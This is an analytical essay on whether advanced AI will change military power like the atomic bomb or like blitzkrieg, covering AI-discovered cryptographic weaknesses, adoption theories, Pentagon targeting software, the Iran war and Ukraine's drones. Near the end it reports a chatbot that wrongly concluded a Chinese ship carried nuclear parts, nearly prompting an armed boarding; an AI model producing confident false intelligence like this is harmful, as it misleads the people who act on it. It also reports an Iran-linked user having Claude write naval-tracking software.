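HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. It had survived two years of expert review. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on it that one researcher had developed with Mythos Preview. The model ran for about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, and its usage cost about $100,000.

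The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of breaking the system, so halving a strength of 128 bits to 64 reduces the attacker's work by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported. No one was using HAWK yet, so the attack gave nobody power over anyone. The attack removed a weak design before banks and armies came to depend on it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks this is about the best time for AI to have become good at codebreaking, because the world is already replacing its older cryptography. He makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

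### The December announcement

In December 2026 the public learned of weaknesses in cryptography that is in use. The first official word came on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other offices said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat." The NSA breaks foreign codes for the United States and helps protect American ones. The same day, it told the owners of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer standards use different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's cryptography.

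Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the US government. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, but they moved up their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard about the discovery through classified channels, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to use it and thought it would remain "the domain of national security." The agency kept its target for the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030.

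Outsiders can only guess how bad the weaknesses are. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of the guesses, several of which concern elliptic-curve cryptography, a method that much of the internet relies on. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one common version was broken. But cryptographers may call a system broken when an attack takes less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is still impractical.

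Many people also confused these weaknesses with a different result. On November 30 Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), but Anthropic said it had become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run. If AI broke the new standards as well as the old ones, defenders would have no obvious alternative to switch to, and the nuclear model would look much stronger.

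For now, the defenders' problem looks more like the blitzkrieg model. The new encryption standards already exist, but each organization has to work out where it uses the old ones. The NSA's requests include an inventory of algorithms and a plan for equipment that cannot be updated (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order made the deadline for US federal agencies five years earlier, but they still have until 2030 to finish.

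### Companies first, governments second

The US government owned the atomic bomb from the start. In 2026 private companies made the discoveries, and the government's codebreakers apparently heard about them afterward. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew. There is a precedent for that, since the NSA knew in the 1970s of a powerful codebreaking technique that academics didn't publish until around 1990. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which is some evidence that the agencies had missed it, although he may not know everything the NSA knows.

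Because two companies found weaknesses separately, neither could count on a long monopoly. But both were American and told the US government first, so the United States may have had an advantage for a while. The companies won't say exactly when they made the discoveries. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, Anthropic has held back its cryptography research since October at the NSA's request. If that is right, the agency probably knew something about two months before the public did.

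The same sources said that OpenAI and Google had paused such research too, and that the NSA was considering stricter rules. These might require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and might let the NSA see any important finding first. The agency has since denied that it is slowing AI down, as Barrett reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

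These proposals resemble the secrecy around the bomb after 1945, but they would probably work less well. The Soviet Union had spies' reports on the American bomb and still had to find uranium and build reactors, which took four years. Someone who learns a mathematical method needs only computers to use it, and foreign researchers can look for it without spies. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the anonymous sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, while by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian is probably right about the long run, but a secret that lasts a year could still be valuable in a war.

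### What would an attacker still need?

A codebreaker has to get hold of the messages, for example by tapping a cable or recording radio signals. Someone then has to pick out the messages that matter from billions of others, understand them, and get the news to a commander in time to use it. This is a good reason to believe Whitehouse about criminals. A large intelligence agency, however, already has the taps and the analysts, so it could use a new method quickly, as the 509th could use the atomic bomb quickly because the B-29 already existed. A country without such an agency would gain far less from the same method.

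Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center in the Second World War, shows how much work can remain after the first breakthrough. Marian Rejewski, a mathematician working for Polish intelligence, worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma cipher machine in 1932. Poland shared its results with Britain and France in July 1939, and Germany conquered Poland that autumn. By then, German changes to the machine had shut the Poles out of most of the messages. Bletchley Park grew to about 9,000 people by early 1945. Radio operators elsewhere wrote down the German signals. At Bletchley, teams ran machines to find each day's settings, translators and analysts pieced together what the messages meant, and clerks kept huge card indexes of names and units. Special units then carried the results to commanders in the field.

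AI could now do much of the translating and indexing of decoded messages, but commanders would still have to use the results well. In May 1941, decoded messages gave the British commander on Crete a detailed account of the coming German airborne attack, but the Germans still took the island.

Hackers face a similar problem with timing. Shutting down an enemy's radar does little good unless aircraft arrive before the enemy restores it. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. The hack was well timed, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv.

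### A secret used at the right moment

The defenders were lucky that Anthropic and OpenAI found these weaknesses and reported them. The government then warned the public, though without details. A government that found the same weaknesses could have kept them secret, and nobody else would have had a new reason to hurry. If American officials learned of the weaknesses in October 2026, and Britain's most important systems aren't all safe until the end of 2030, the gap is more than four years, about as long as the atomic monopoly. Many systems will switch to post-quantum protection sooner, and about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has it.

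Some of the power could also come immediately. The NSA warned, in an announcement that Tsai quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An agency that had stored an enemy's messages for years could start reading them as soon as it had a practical way to decrypt them. Even if the enemy changed its cryptography the next day, the messages already collected would remain exposed. This is probably the closest that AI codebreaking comes to the nuclear model, although old messages lose value and someone still has to analyze them.

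A weakness in digital signatures might let an attacker pass off hostile software as an official update in the first hours of a war. But a large attack would probably reveal the weakness, so the attacker might be able to use it only once. A careful codebreaker can secretly read messages for much longer. During the Second World War, the British often flew a reconnaissance plane within sight of an enemy convoy before attacking it, so that the enemy would blame the plane and keep trusting its codes.

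Successful codebreaking is also hard for outsiders to detect. The bombing of Hiroshima was public knowledge within days, but Britain kept secret that it had broken Enigma for almost thirty years after the war. So the lack of a visible military gain in 2026 is only weak evidence that no government made one.

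## Why do others expect advanced AI to follow the blitzkrieg model?

Most people who expect AI to follow the blitzkrieg model think of it as an ingredient rather than a weapon. An army can't do much with an AI model until it builds the model into drones, headquarters and supply systems, and its rivals will probably have similar models. But they disagree about how quickly AI will change armed forces and who will gain. Some compare AI to the combustion engine and think armies' choices will determine how useful it is. Others compare it to electricity, which took decades to spread and helped the countries with the strongest electrical industries. A team at the RAND Corporation makes the much more radical assumption that AI ends the shortage of human brainpower, and still finds that using it well would be largely an organizational problem.

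### An engine rather than a weapon

The engine comparison comes from Horowitz, who also devised adoption-capacity theory. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he calls AI an enabler. The combustion engine made tanks, trucks and bombers possible, but each army had to decide which to build and how to use them. AI could similarly steer vehicles, interpret information or help coordinate an operation. The MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone flown by a pilot on the ground, would look the same from the outside if an algorithm flew it instead.

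These uses require very different amounts of reorganization. Project Maven, an American program that uses AI to review drone video, was fairly easy to accept because it threatened nobody's status. Swarms of cheap drones would threaten the fighter pilots who dominate the US Air Force, and a system that helped manage whole battles would need new kinds of specialists and a way to promote them. Horowitz cites the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The US Navy passed over an armed successor and paid for the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed fighters. The navy chose the drone that would change less about how it fights, though it may have had good reasons to want a tanker.

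If commercial AI gives all the leading armies similar systems, Horowitz expects training, plans and force design to make the difference between them, as they did between Germany and France in 1940. He also considers the possibility that rivals would struggle to copy software for managing a battle, because it has no obvious civilian equivalent. The first army to build it could then keep its lead for longer, though it would still have to reorganize to use it.

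This way of thinking is older than modern AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, traces it to Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Marshall held that technology makes a military revolution possible, but that the revolution itself comes when militaries adopt new ways of fighting and, often, new organizations. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons as well as blitzkrieg, and Strategic Air Command's troubles in 1948 fit his view well.

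Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue against an AI agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear programs, but the differences they list between AI and nuclear weapons also matter for military power. AI has a great many strategic uses, while nuclear fission has one dominant use. Governments can restrict the plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs, but anyone can copy software, and smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips into China despite export controls. Finally, a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while AI becomes more valuable as it improves.

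That last difference matters most for choosing between the two models, and Horowitz and Kahn probably exaggerate it. Nuclear strength also comes in degrees, as the weakness of the American force in the late 1940s shows. And steady improvement in AI could bring sudden military gains. An army that can almost break its enemy's codes learns nothing from them, but slightly better AI might let it read everything.

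### What electricity did to armies

*Engines of power*, a 2023 article by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, argues that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many small uses across the whole force, so nobody can predict its effect by looking at one weapon. In their account, the technology also makes civilian factories more productive, which lets a country build more of everything else. Both effects take decades, because people have to invent related equipment, learn new skills and rearrange their organizations.

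Their main evidence is the history of electricity. In the late nineteenth century, many people expected electric weapons. An 1889 publication imagined engines that would deliver shocks on the battlefield, and a 1911 magazine forecast that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up the enemy's ammunition stores. Armed forces instead used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns. On the new battleships built before the First World War, electrical communications and range finders let crews direct the heavy guns at long range from a central position.

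All this took a long time. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had radio by 1900, but its worldwide network was still patchy in 1914, and Germany didn't give its air force complete radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have begun to integrate radio in 1899 but took 15 years, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Similarly, American factories didn't electrify widely until the 1920s, about four decades after the main inventions.

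Armed forces also depended on civilians for people and equipment. Before the First World War, the US Army paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army's coastal forts ran on direct current, but keeping a separate system was expensive, so the army moved toward the alternating current that civilian utilities used.

Russia tried to electrify its military without a strong electrical industry. It trained scientists and subsidized companies, and it had some successes, including good electric mines and the first use of radio jamming in battle, in 1904. But it relied on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans had access to detailed Russian messages and marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

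Ding and Dafoe conclude that the lack of an electrical industry held Russia back more than general backwardness, such as poverty or officers' dislike of new things. They tested this by looking at submarines, which arrived in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia kept up much better in submarines. It had 18 before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912.

The submarine test is clever, but it covers only two countries and two technologies. A navy can run 18 submarines with a few experts, while an army needs thousands of people who can use telephones and radios. Scale might explain the gap as well as industry does. Russian submarines also suffered from dependence on German engines, so they weren't free of the problem either.

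If Ding and Dafoe are right, armies will benefit from AI, a general-purpose technology, through hundreds of smaller changes rather than one bold change like Germany's regrouping of its tanks in 1940. The army that gains most will be the one that can hire and buy from the strongest civilian industry. That could well favor the United States, whereas adoption-capacity theory predicts that leading powers will struggle when they have to reorganize. Ding and Dafoe also doubt Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI could spread quickly and narrow the gaps between countries, since an army needed far more than one generator to electrify. Their theory describes the end of the Second World War better than its beginning. American industry, which by then used far more electricity, built more than 250,000 planes, more than Britain and Germany combined.

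RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* draws on a similar idea to urge the United States to prepare for a marathon to spread AI widely rather than a sprint to AGI.

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the same timeline as electricity, counting from the advances of the early 2010s, its full military effect might not come until around the 2050s. That is when AI would have spread through most of an armed force. The first important use, such as a wonder weapon, could come much earlier even if the rest of their argument is right. They count radar among the most significant military uses of electricity, and Britain needed less than five years to get from the first radar trial to a dependable system.

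### When brainpower is no longer scarce

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND (2026) ask what happens to war if human brainpower stops being a bottleneck. They consider four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. They advise the US military to use AI in ways that favor "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience."

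The RAND team, whose reasoning is summarized in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, expects AI to help the hider at least as much as the finder. An army could use AI to direct swarms of decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. The finder has to combine data from many sensors, a problem that computer scientists call NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This supports the team's view less than it seems to, because computers often find good enough answers to NP-hard problems. The team's better argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't analyze information it doesn't have. If the team is right, finding submarines will be harder than proponents of the wonder-weapon argument expect.

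The RAND team makes a similar argument about command. It expects armies to keep mission command, which the German army used in 1940 and which leaves local units to choose how to reach their goals. One might instead expect AI to put a single machine in charge of everything, or to let every drone decide for itself. But frontline units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and AI can make both smarter without giving either the other's information.

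In cyberspace, an attacker currently needs only one flaw, while the defender has to protect everything. AI might help defenders more than attackers by writing software with far fewer flaws. However, an AI system that guards a network is also a target, and anyone who takes it over gains access to the whole network.

### 300 jets against 950 drones

The competition between quantity and quality is the easiest to put into numbers. ScienceBlog describes an air force with 300 superb autonomous fighters that have a ninefold advantage in quality, facing 950 cheaper drones. It uses a formula from the First World War known as Lanchester's square law, after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. A force's strength in this law is the quality of each aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft:

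- The jets score 9 × 300² = 810,000.
- The drones score 1 × 950² = 902,500.

The drones win, and the square root of the difference gives the number left at the end, about 304.

Numbers count twice because an extra drone adds to its side's fire and gives the enemy another target. "Ninefold" means that each jet shoots down drones nine times as fast as each drone shoots down jets. Because the jets are outnumbered by more than three to one, at the start they shoot down fewer than three drones for every jet lost, rather than nine.

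The law makes strong assumptions. Every aircraft can fire at any enemy from the beginning and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys the last one. Kill rates never change, and nobody retreats, runs out of missiles or receives reinforcements. Real air battles break all of these assumptions, and fairly small changes reverse the result:

| How the drones fight | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
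| All 950 at once | Drones | About 304 |
| Only 880 arrive | Jets | About 63 |
| Two waves of 475 | Jets | About 200 |
| One-on-one duels | Jets | About 194 |

(In the last row the law no longer applies, and the jets really do get nine kills for each loss.)

The cheaper force wins only if it can get nearly all its drones to the same place at the same time and divide the targets sensibly among them. That takes bases, launch crews, communications and a lot of practice.

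Because the law squares numbers but not quality, doubling the quality of a fleet's aircraft strengthens it only as much as adding 41 percent more of the old ones. Inventing a better aircraft therefore gives a country little advantage until it builds many of them.

The RAND team takes its ninefold figure from 1945, when the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that advantage over the American P-51. Three times as many P-51s would have offset it. According to ScienceBlog, the team thinks a ninefold advantage is about the most one side can get over a sophisticated rival. AI makes large fleets cheaper. A robotic fighter like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost about a fifth as much as a J-20, a crewed Chinese fighter. At that ratio, 950 robotic fighters would cost about two-thirds as much as 300 J-20s. They would also need no pilot training, and an air force could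 store them for years, like missiles.

Supporters of the nuclear model would dispute the ninefold limit, because Germany's enemies in 1945 were inventing new weapons about as fast as Germany was. If AI gave one side decades of extra research, its advantage might be a hundredfold, and the other side would need ten times as many aircraft to match it. The formula would be useless against a weapon that disabled every drone at once, perhaps by hacking their control software, because extra drones would no longer divide the enemy's fire.

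The RAND team's conclusion is persuasive, though, when the rival is at a similar level. They think a military that only adds AI to its existing methods will lose to one that rethinks them. For the Pentagon, this would mean accepting the loss of many drones, not loading each one with expensive features, and treating deception as a central task.

### Is history a good guide?

The obvious weakness of the engine comparison is that Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, such as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. His 2018 article cites surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected AI to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. The hacking and codebreaking of 2026 came from far more general models. Horowitz left AGI out of his analysis, except to say that it probably wouldn't arrive so suddenly that one country could lock in its lead before others caught up. He and Kahn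 concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. They may be right, but this doesn't answer the argument that AI could invent a wonder weapon.

The electricity comparison is flawed because AI can suggest uses for itself, write the software and do some of the work of scarce specialists. With electricity, people had to think of the searchlight and the radio, and armies had to compete for the few electricians available. Black (2025), in *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, likens AI to the combustion engine but adds that this time "the revolution is a cognitive one." Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence*, says nuclear weapons were arguably less revolutionary than AI because they didn't change the psychology of strategy. Ding and Dafoe themselves mention that some AI differs from electricity in its autonomy.

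How much time this saves depends on what caused the delays. If armies were slow because nobody had thought of the right uses, AI should help a great deal. But the American naval officers who resisted radio understood it well enough to see that it threatened their independence, and a better radio would not have removed that objection. AI would shorten that kind of delay only if it could also take over some of the organizing, or if a war forced the officers to accept the change.

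Past technologies are also an uncertain guide to how fast AI will take effect. Ding and Dafoe note some evidence that the wait between a new general-purpose technology and its economic benefits has shortened. If AI took half as long as electricity, its full military effect would come in the early 2030s instead of the 2050s. Both dates are little more than guesses, because steam, electricity and computers are too few cases to establish a trend.

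The Pentagon is already ahead of most large private companies in putting AI to use, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. But Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses the case of autonomous drones to identify eight bottlenecks that could still slow the military's adoption of AI. Both can be true, because an officer can learn to use a chatbot in an afternoon without changing how a division fights.

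## What have armed forces gained from AI so far?

AI has made some military work much faster, especially choosing targets, but there is little evidence so far that this speed wins wars. In 2026 the United States used AI to help bomb Iran at a record pace, and almost nine months later Iran was still fighting. Ukraine has probably gained more from much simpler AI, because it had already rebuilt part of its armed forces around cheap drones. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's mistake reportedly brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship.

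### The order of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. His memo launched seven projects, each with a single leader and a tight schedule. They include drone swarms, AI agents that help manage battles, and a website that gives staff access to chatbots, according to the *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes the memo's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive the department's rules on testing, contracting and hiring.

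Some of this fits the blitzkrieg model, since Hegseth was trying to change how a huge organization works. But he chose to measure delivery. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he told the Pentagon's AI office to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" and report on them at least monthly. A force could do very well on such metrics without fighting any better, just as France had plenty of tanks in 1940 but still lost to Germany.

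Eighteen days before the memo, Morgan Plummer, a former army officer and Pentagon official, had warned against reorganizing around AI too early. His main example in *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) is the Pentomic Army of the 1950s. The US Army expected to fight with small nuclear weapons, so it replaced its regiments with "battle groups" that could spread out and survive. The groups proved too small for long fights, and their command posts were too scattered to direct them. By Plummer's account, the experiment took nearly a decade and left the army less ready for the wars it might have to fight.

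An army can reorganize around a weapon it will never use, which is a good objection to a simple version of the blitzkrieg model. Plummer would use AI now for intelligence analysis, supply and administration, but wait to create new kinds of units until soldiers trust the systems. He mentions a test in which marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon and its sensors didn't detect them.

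### What Maven does

The Maven Smart System is the most important military AI the Pentagon has discussed in public. It grew out of Project Maven, a drone-video program that began in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how it works.

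The software puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals on one map. The version that American forces in the Middle East used in 2024 drew on 179 sources. AI models put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An officer can select a target, compare the time, distance and fuel involved in hitting it with different aircraft or missiles, order the strike and watch the result. Analysts can also ask questions in ordinary English through a language model, which so far has been Anthropic's Claude, despite the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

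Before Maven, staff copied the same information by hand among eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who first ran the project, said people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. To change this, the Pentagon had to connect systems that used incompatible formats and teach a growing number of units to work from one screen. In March 2026 it made Maven a permanent program with its own budget line.

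Maven therefore closely resembles Fighter Command's filter room. The Iran war came nine years after Project Maven began, twice as long as Britain took to build its radar system, though the United States was in less of a hurry and had used parts of Maven earlier. But Maven has changed how the force fights less than the filter room did, since it helps the same aircraft hit the same kinds of targets sooner.

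### How much faster?

Most figures for Maven's speed come from the Pentagon, Palantir or unnamed officials. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises that the army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, relays a *Washington Post* report and a claim by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar.

| Claim | Improvement it implies | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war | 100 times fewer people | Army exercises |
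| Capacity rose from under 100 targets a day to 5,000 | More than 50 times as many targets | *Washington Post* |
| One person did in two weeks what took 50 to 100 analysts six months | 650 to 1,300 times less labor | Palantir |

An anonymous official also told the journalist Katrina Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. The combined speedup is fiftyfold, which matches the *Post*'s figure, so it may be the same estimate.

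All of these figures describe how quickly people can prepare targets, but hitting them is slower. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on February 28. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense, or about 340 a day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* put the usual pace at 300 to 500 a day. If Maven really could handle 5,000 a day, it could supply targets at least ten times faster than the force was hitting them. The supply of aircraft, bombs and crews probably limited the pace of strikes, as one would expect from Weisiger's argument about factories.

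Even so, the United States and Israel hit more targets per day in Iran than in any of their other campaigns in recent decades, according to *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. The rate was about half as high in the opening days of Israel's bombing of Gaza in 2023. This comparison relies on the two militaries' own numbers, and it can't isolate Maven's effect, because two air forces were bombing Iran together and Israel was already using AI to suggest targets in Gaza.

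### What did the bombing achieve?

Defence Industry Europe's *Operation Epic Fury* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listing three aims: to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy, and the industry that could replace them. The campaign made real progress on the first aim. CSIS found that Iranian launches fell rapidly after four days and then stayed far below their early level, although they never stopped.

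It is much harder to say how much of this was due to AI. The United States could already destroy a weaker country's air defenses and missile sites before Maven existed, as it did in Iraq in 1991. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the air force's special operations command, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). If he is right, that matters more than saving staff hours, but he was describing his own force and is not an independent source.

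The larger results were poor. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers risked the Strait of Hormuz. The first day's strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son had replaced him. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had hit most of the targets on their list. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." In 1949, Harmon's committee had reached a similar conclusion about atomic bombing.

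Also on the first day, an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed 156 people according to O'Connor and more than 170 according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). It was one of the deadliest American attacks on civilians in decades. News reports have blamed the strike on old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon hasn't released its investigation. If the reports are right, the targeting staff lacked a safeguard like the British plotters' fifteen-minute limit on the age of their information.

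Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian deaths, thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results. He points out that militaries rarely ask for AI tools that help prevent harm to civilians, so they don't get them. Faster targeting doesn't seem to have made strikes safer for civilians in earlier campaigns. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

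Iran's side may also have gained something from American AI. In September Anthropic said it had stopped an Iran-linked user who had Claude write software to track US naval forces from public information, such as ship transponders and commercial satellite images. This took very little money or organization, which fits the nuclear model, in which using an invention is easy. There is no public evidence that the software helped Iran hit a ship.

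### The "Super Intelligence Office"

On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump told the government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The office got a new logo and web address, but Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that its programs, including Maven, would continue as before. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that some experts consider the term "more aspirational than accurate". Maven is far from superintelligence as AI researchers usually use the word, and the new name is not evidence for either the nuclear or the blitzkrieg model.

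### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's best-known weapon is the first-person-view drone, a small aircraft that carries a bomb and often costs only a few hundred dollars. The pilot sees through its camera and flies it into the target. Russian forces try to jam the radio link, which is weakest in the last few hundred meters, when the drone drops close to the ground. To get around this, AI-assisted guidance lets the pilot mark the target on the screen from a distance. A small onboard computer, running AI far simpler than a chatbot, then tracks the target and steers the drone the rest of the way.

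Kateryna Bondar, who studied these systems for CSIS, estimated in 2025 that automatic guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 or 80 percent. If so, an army could do as much damage with a fifth of the drones. Almost all such figures come from Ukrainian units and manufacturers, though, and both have reasons to want more orders. The guidance also works less well in fog, at night without a thermal camera, or against a well-hidden target.

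Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported in February 2025 that drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage and destruction of Russian equipment in the war in Ukraine. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. People steered most of these drones all the way, so the damage figure measures what cheap drones achieved and is weak evidence of what AI contributed.

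Ukraine made major organizational changes to get this far. In February 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered a separate service for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, so that drone commanders wouldn't have to compete for people and money inside an army run by artillery and infantry officers. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, claimed in 2025 that the service had about 2 percent of Ukraine's troops and accounted for about a third of the targets destroyed. Many drone units also deal directly with the workshops that supply them. When Russia starts jamming a new frequency, the pilots tell the engineers, who may have a modified drone at the front within weeks.

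Ukraine's government built a scoring system on top of this. Units upload video of their strikes, officials check it and award points, and the units exchange the points for drones and other equipment. In the spring of 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20. The system gives the most successful units more weapons and shows manufacturers what front-line units want. LeMay's radar bomb scoring had a similar purpose, but Ukraine scores real attacks. One weakness is that pilots may chase points and neglect results that are hard to film, such as making the enemy stop using a supply route.

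Russia caught up quickly and was sometimes ahead. In 2024 it was the first to make heavy use of drones that trail a thin fiber-optic cable and so can't be jammed, and Ukraine then copied them. Russia also set up an elite drone organization, Rubikon, that hunts Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles. By November 2025 it had its own Unmanned Systems Forces, about a year and a half after Ukraine's service began work. Both sides buy many of the same parts from China. This competition looks very much like the blitzkrieg model, except that neither side's lead has lasted long enough to produce anything like the German breakthrough at Sedan.

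### A revolution or an evolution?

Eric Schmidt and Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that drones and AI are transforming war and that the United States should reorganize its forces to match. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued the opposite in the same magazine a year earlier. He pointed out that heavy tank losses are nothing new, since Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had at the start of the year. Armies in Ukraine still survived by digging in, spreading out and hiding, and attacks still succeeded against shallow, badly prepared defenses.

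Stephen Biddle's case is weaker now because he wrote before drones did most of the damage. By 2025 drones made it dangerous to drive anywhere within several miles of the front, and both armies had to change how they moved troops and supplies. But Watling and Reynolds also found that drones worked best together with artillery, which resembles combined arms with drones added. "Revolution" is at least a reasonable word for drones, but the evidence from Ukraine so far supports "evolution" for AI, because a guidance chip mostly makes an existing weapon hit more often.

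### The Chinese ship

The incident with the Chinese ship happened during the Iran war. CNN first reported it on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ten days later, Sam Biddle complained in The Intercept that the tech world was paying it too little attention (*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, 2026). The fullest summary is *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

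By this account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military looking like any other. Armed Americans prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

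Every account of the incident relies on CNN's four anonymous sources. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. Three Democratic senators have asked for an investigation of this incident and the Minab strike, but the material they released doesn't independently establish either failure, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

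One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". The incident could have led to human extinction, as Sam Biddle thinks, but that is unlikely. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious but did not go to war. An armed boarding at sea would have been more dangerous than that inspection, especially if someone had opened fire.

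The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake without AI. AI made it easier for one analyst to produce a finished report with the polish that readers had learned to associate with careful work. According to CNN, different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, and there is no common standard for checking the systems' output. At Pearl Harbor an officer dismissed a correct radar warning, and in 2026 the military still had no dependable way to decide which information to believe, although its supply of information was much better.

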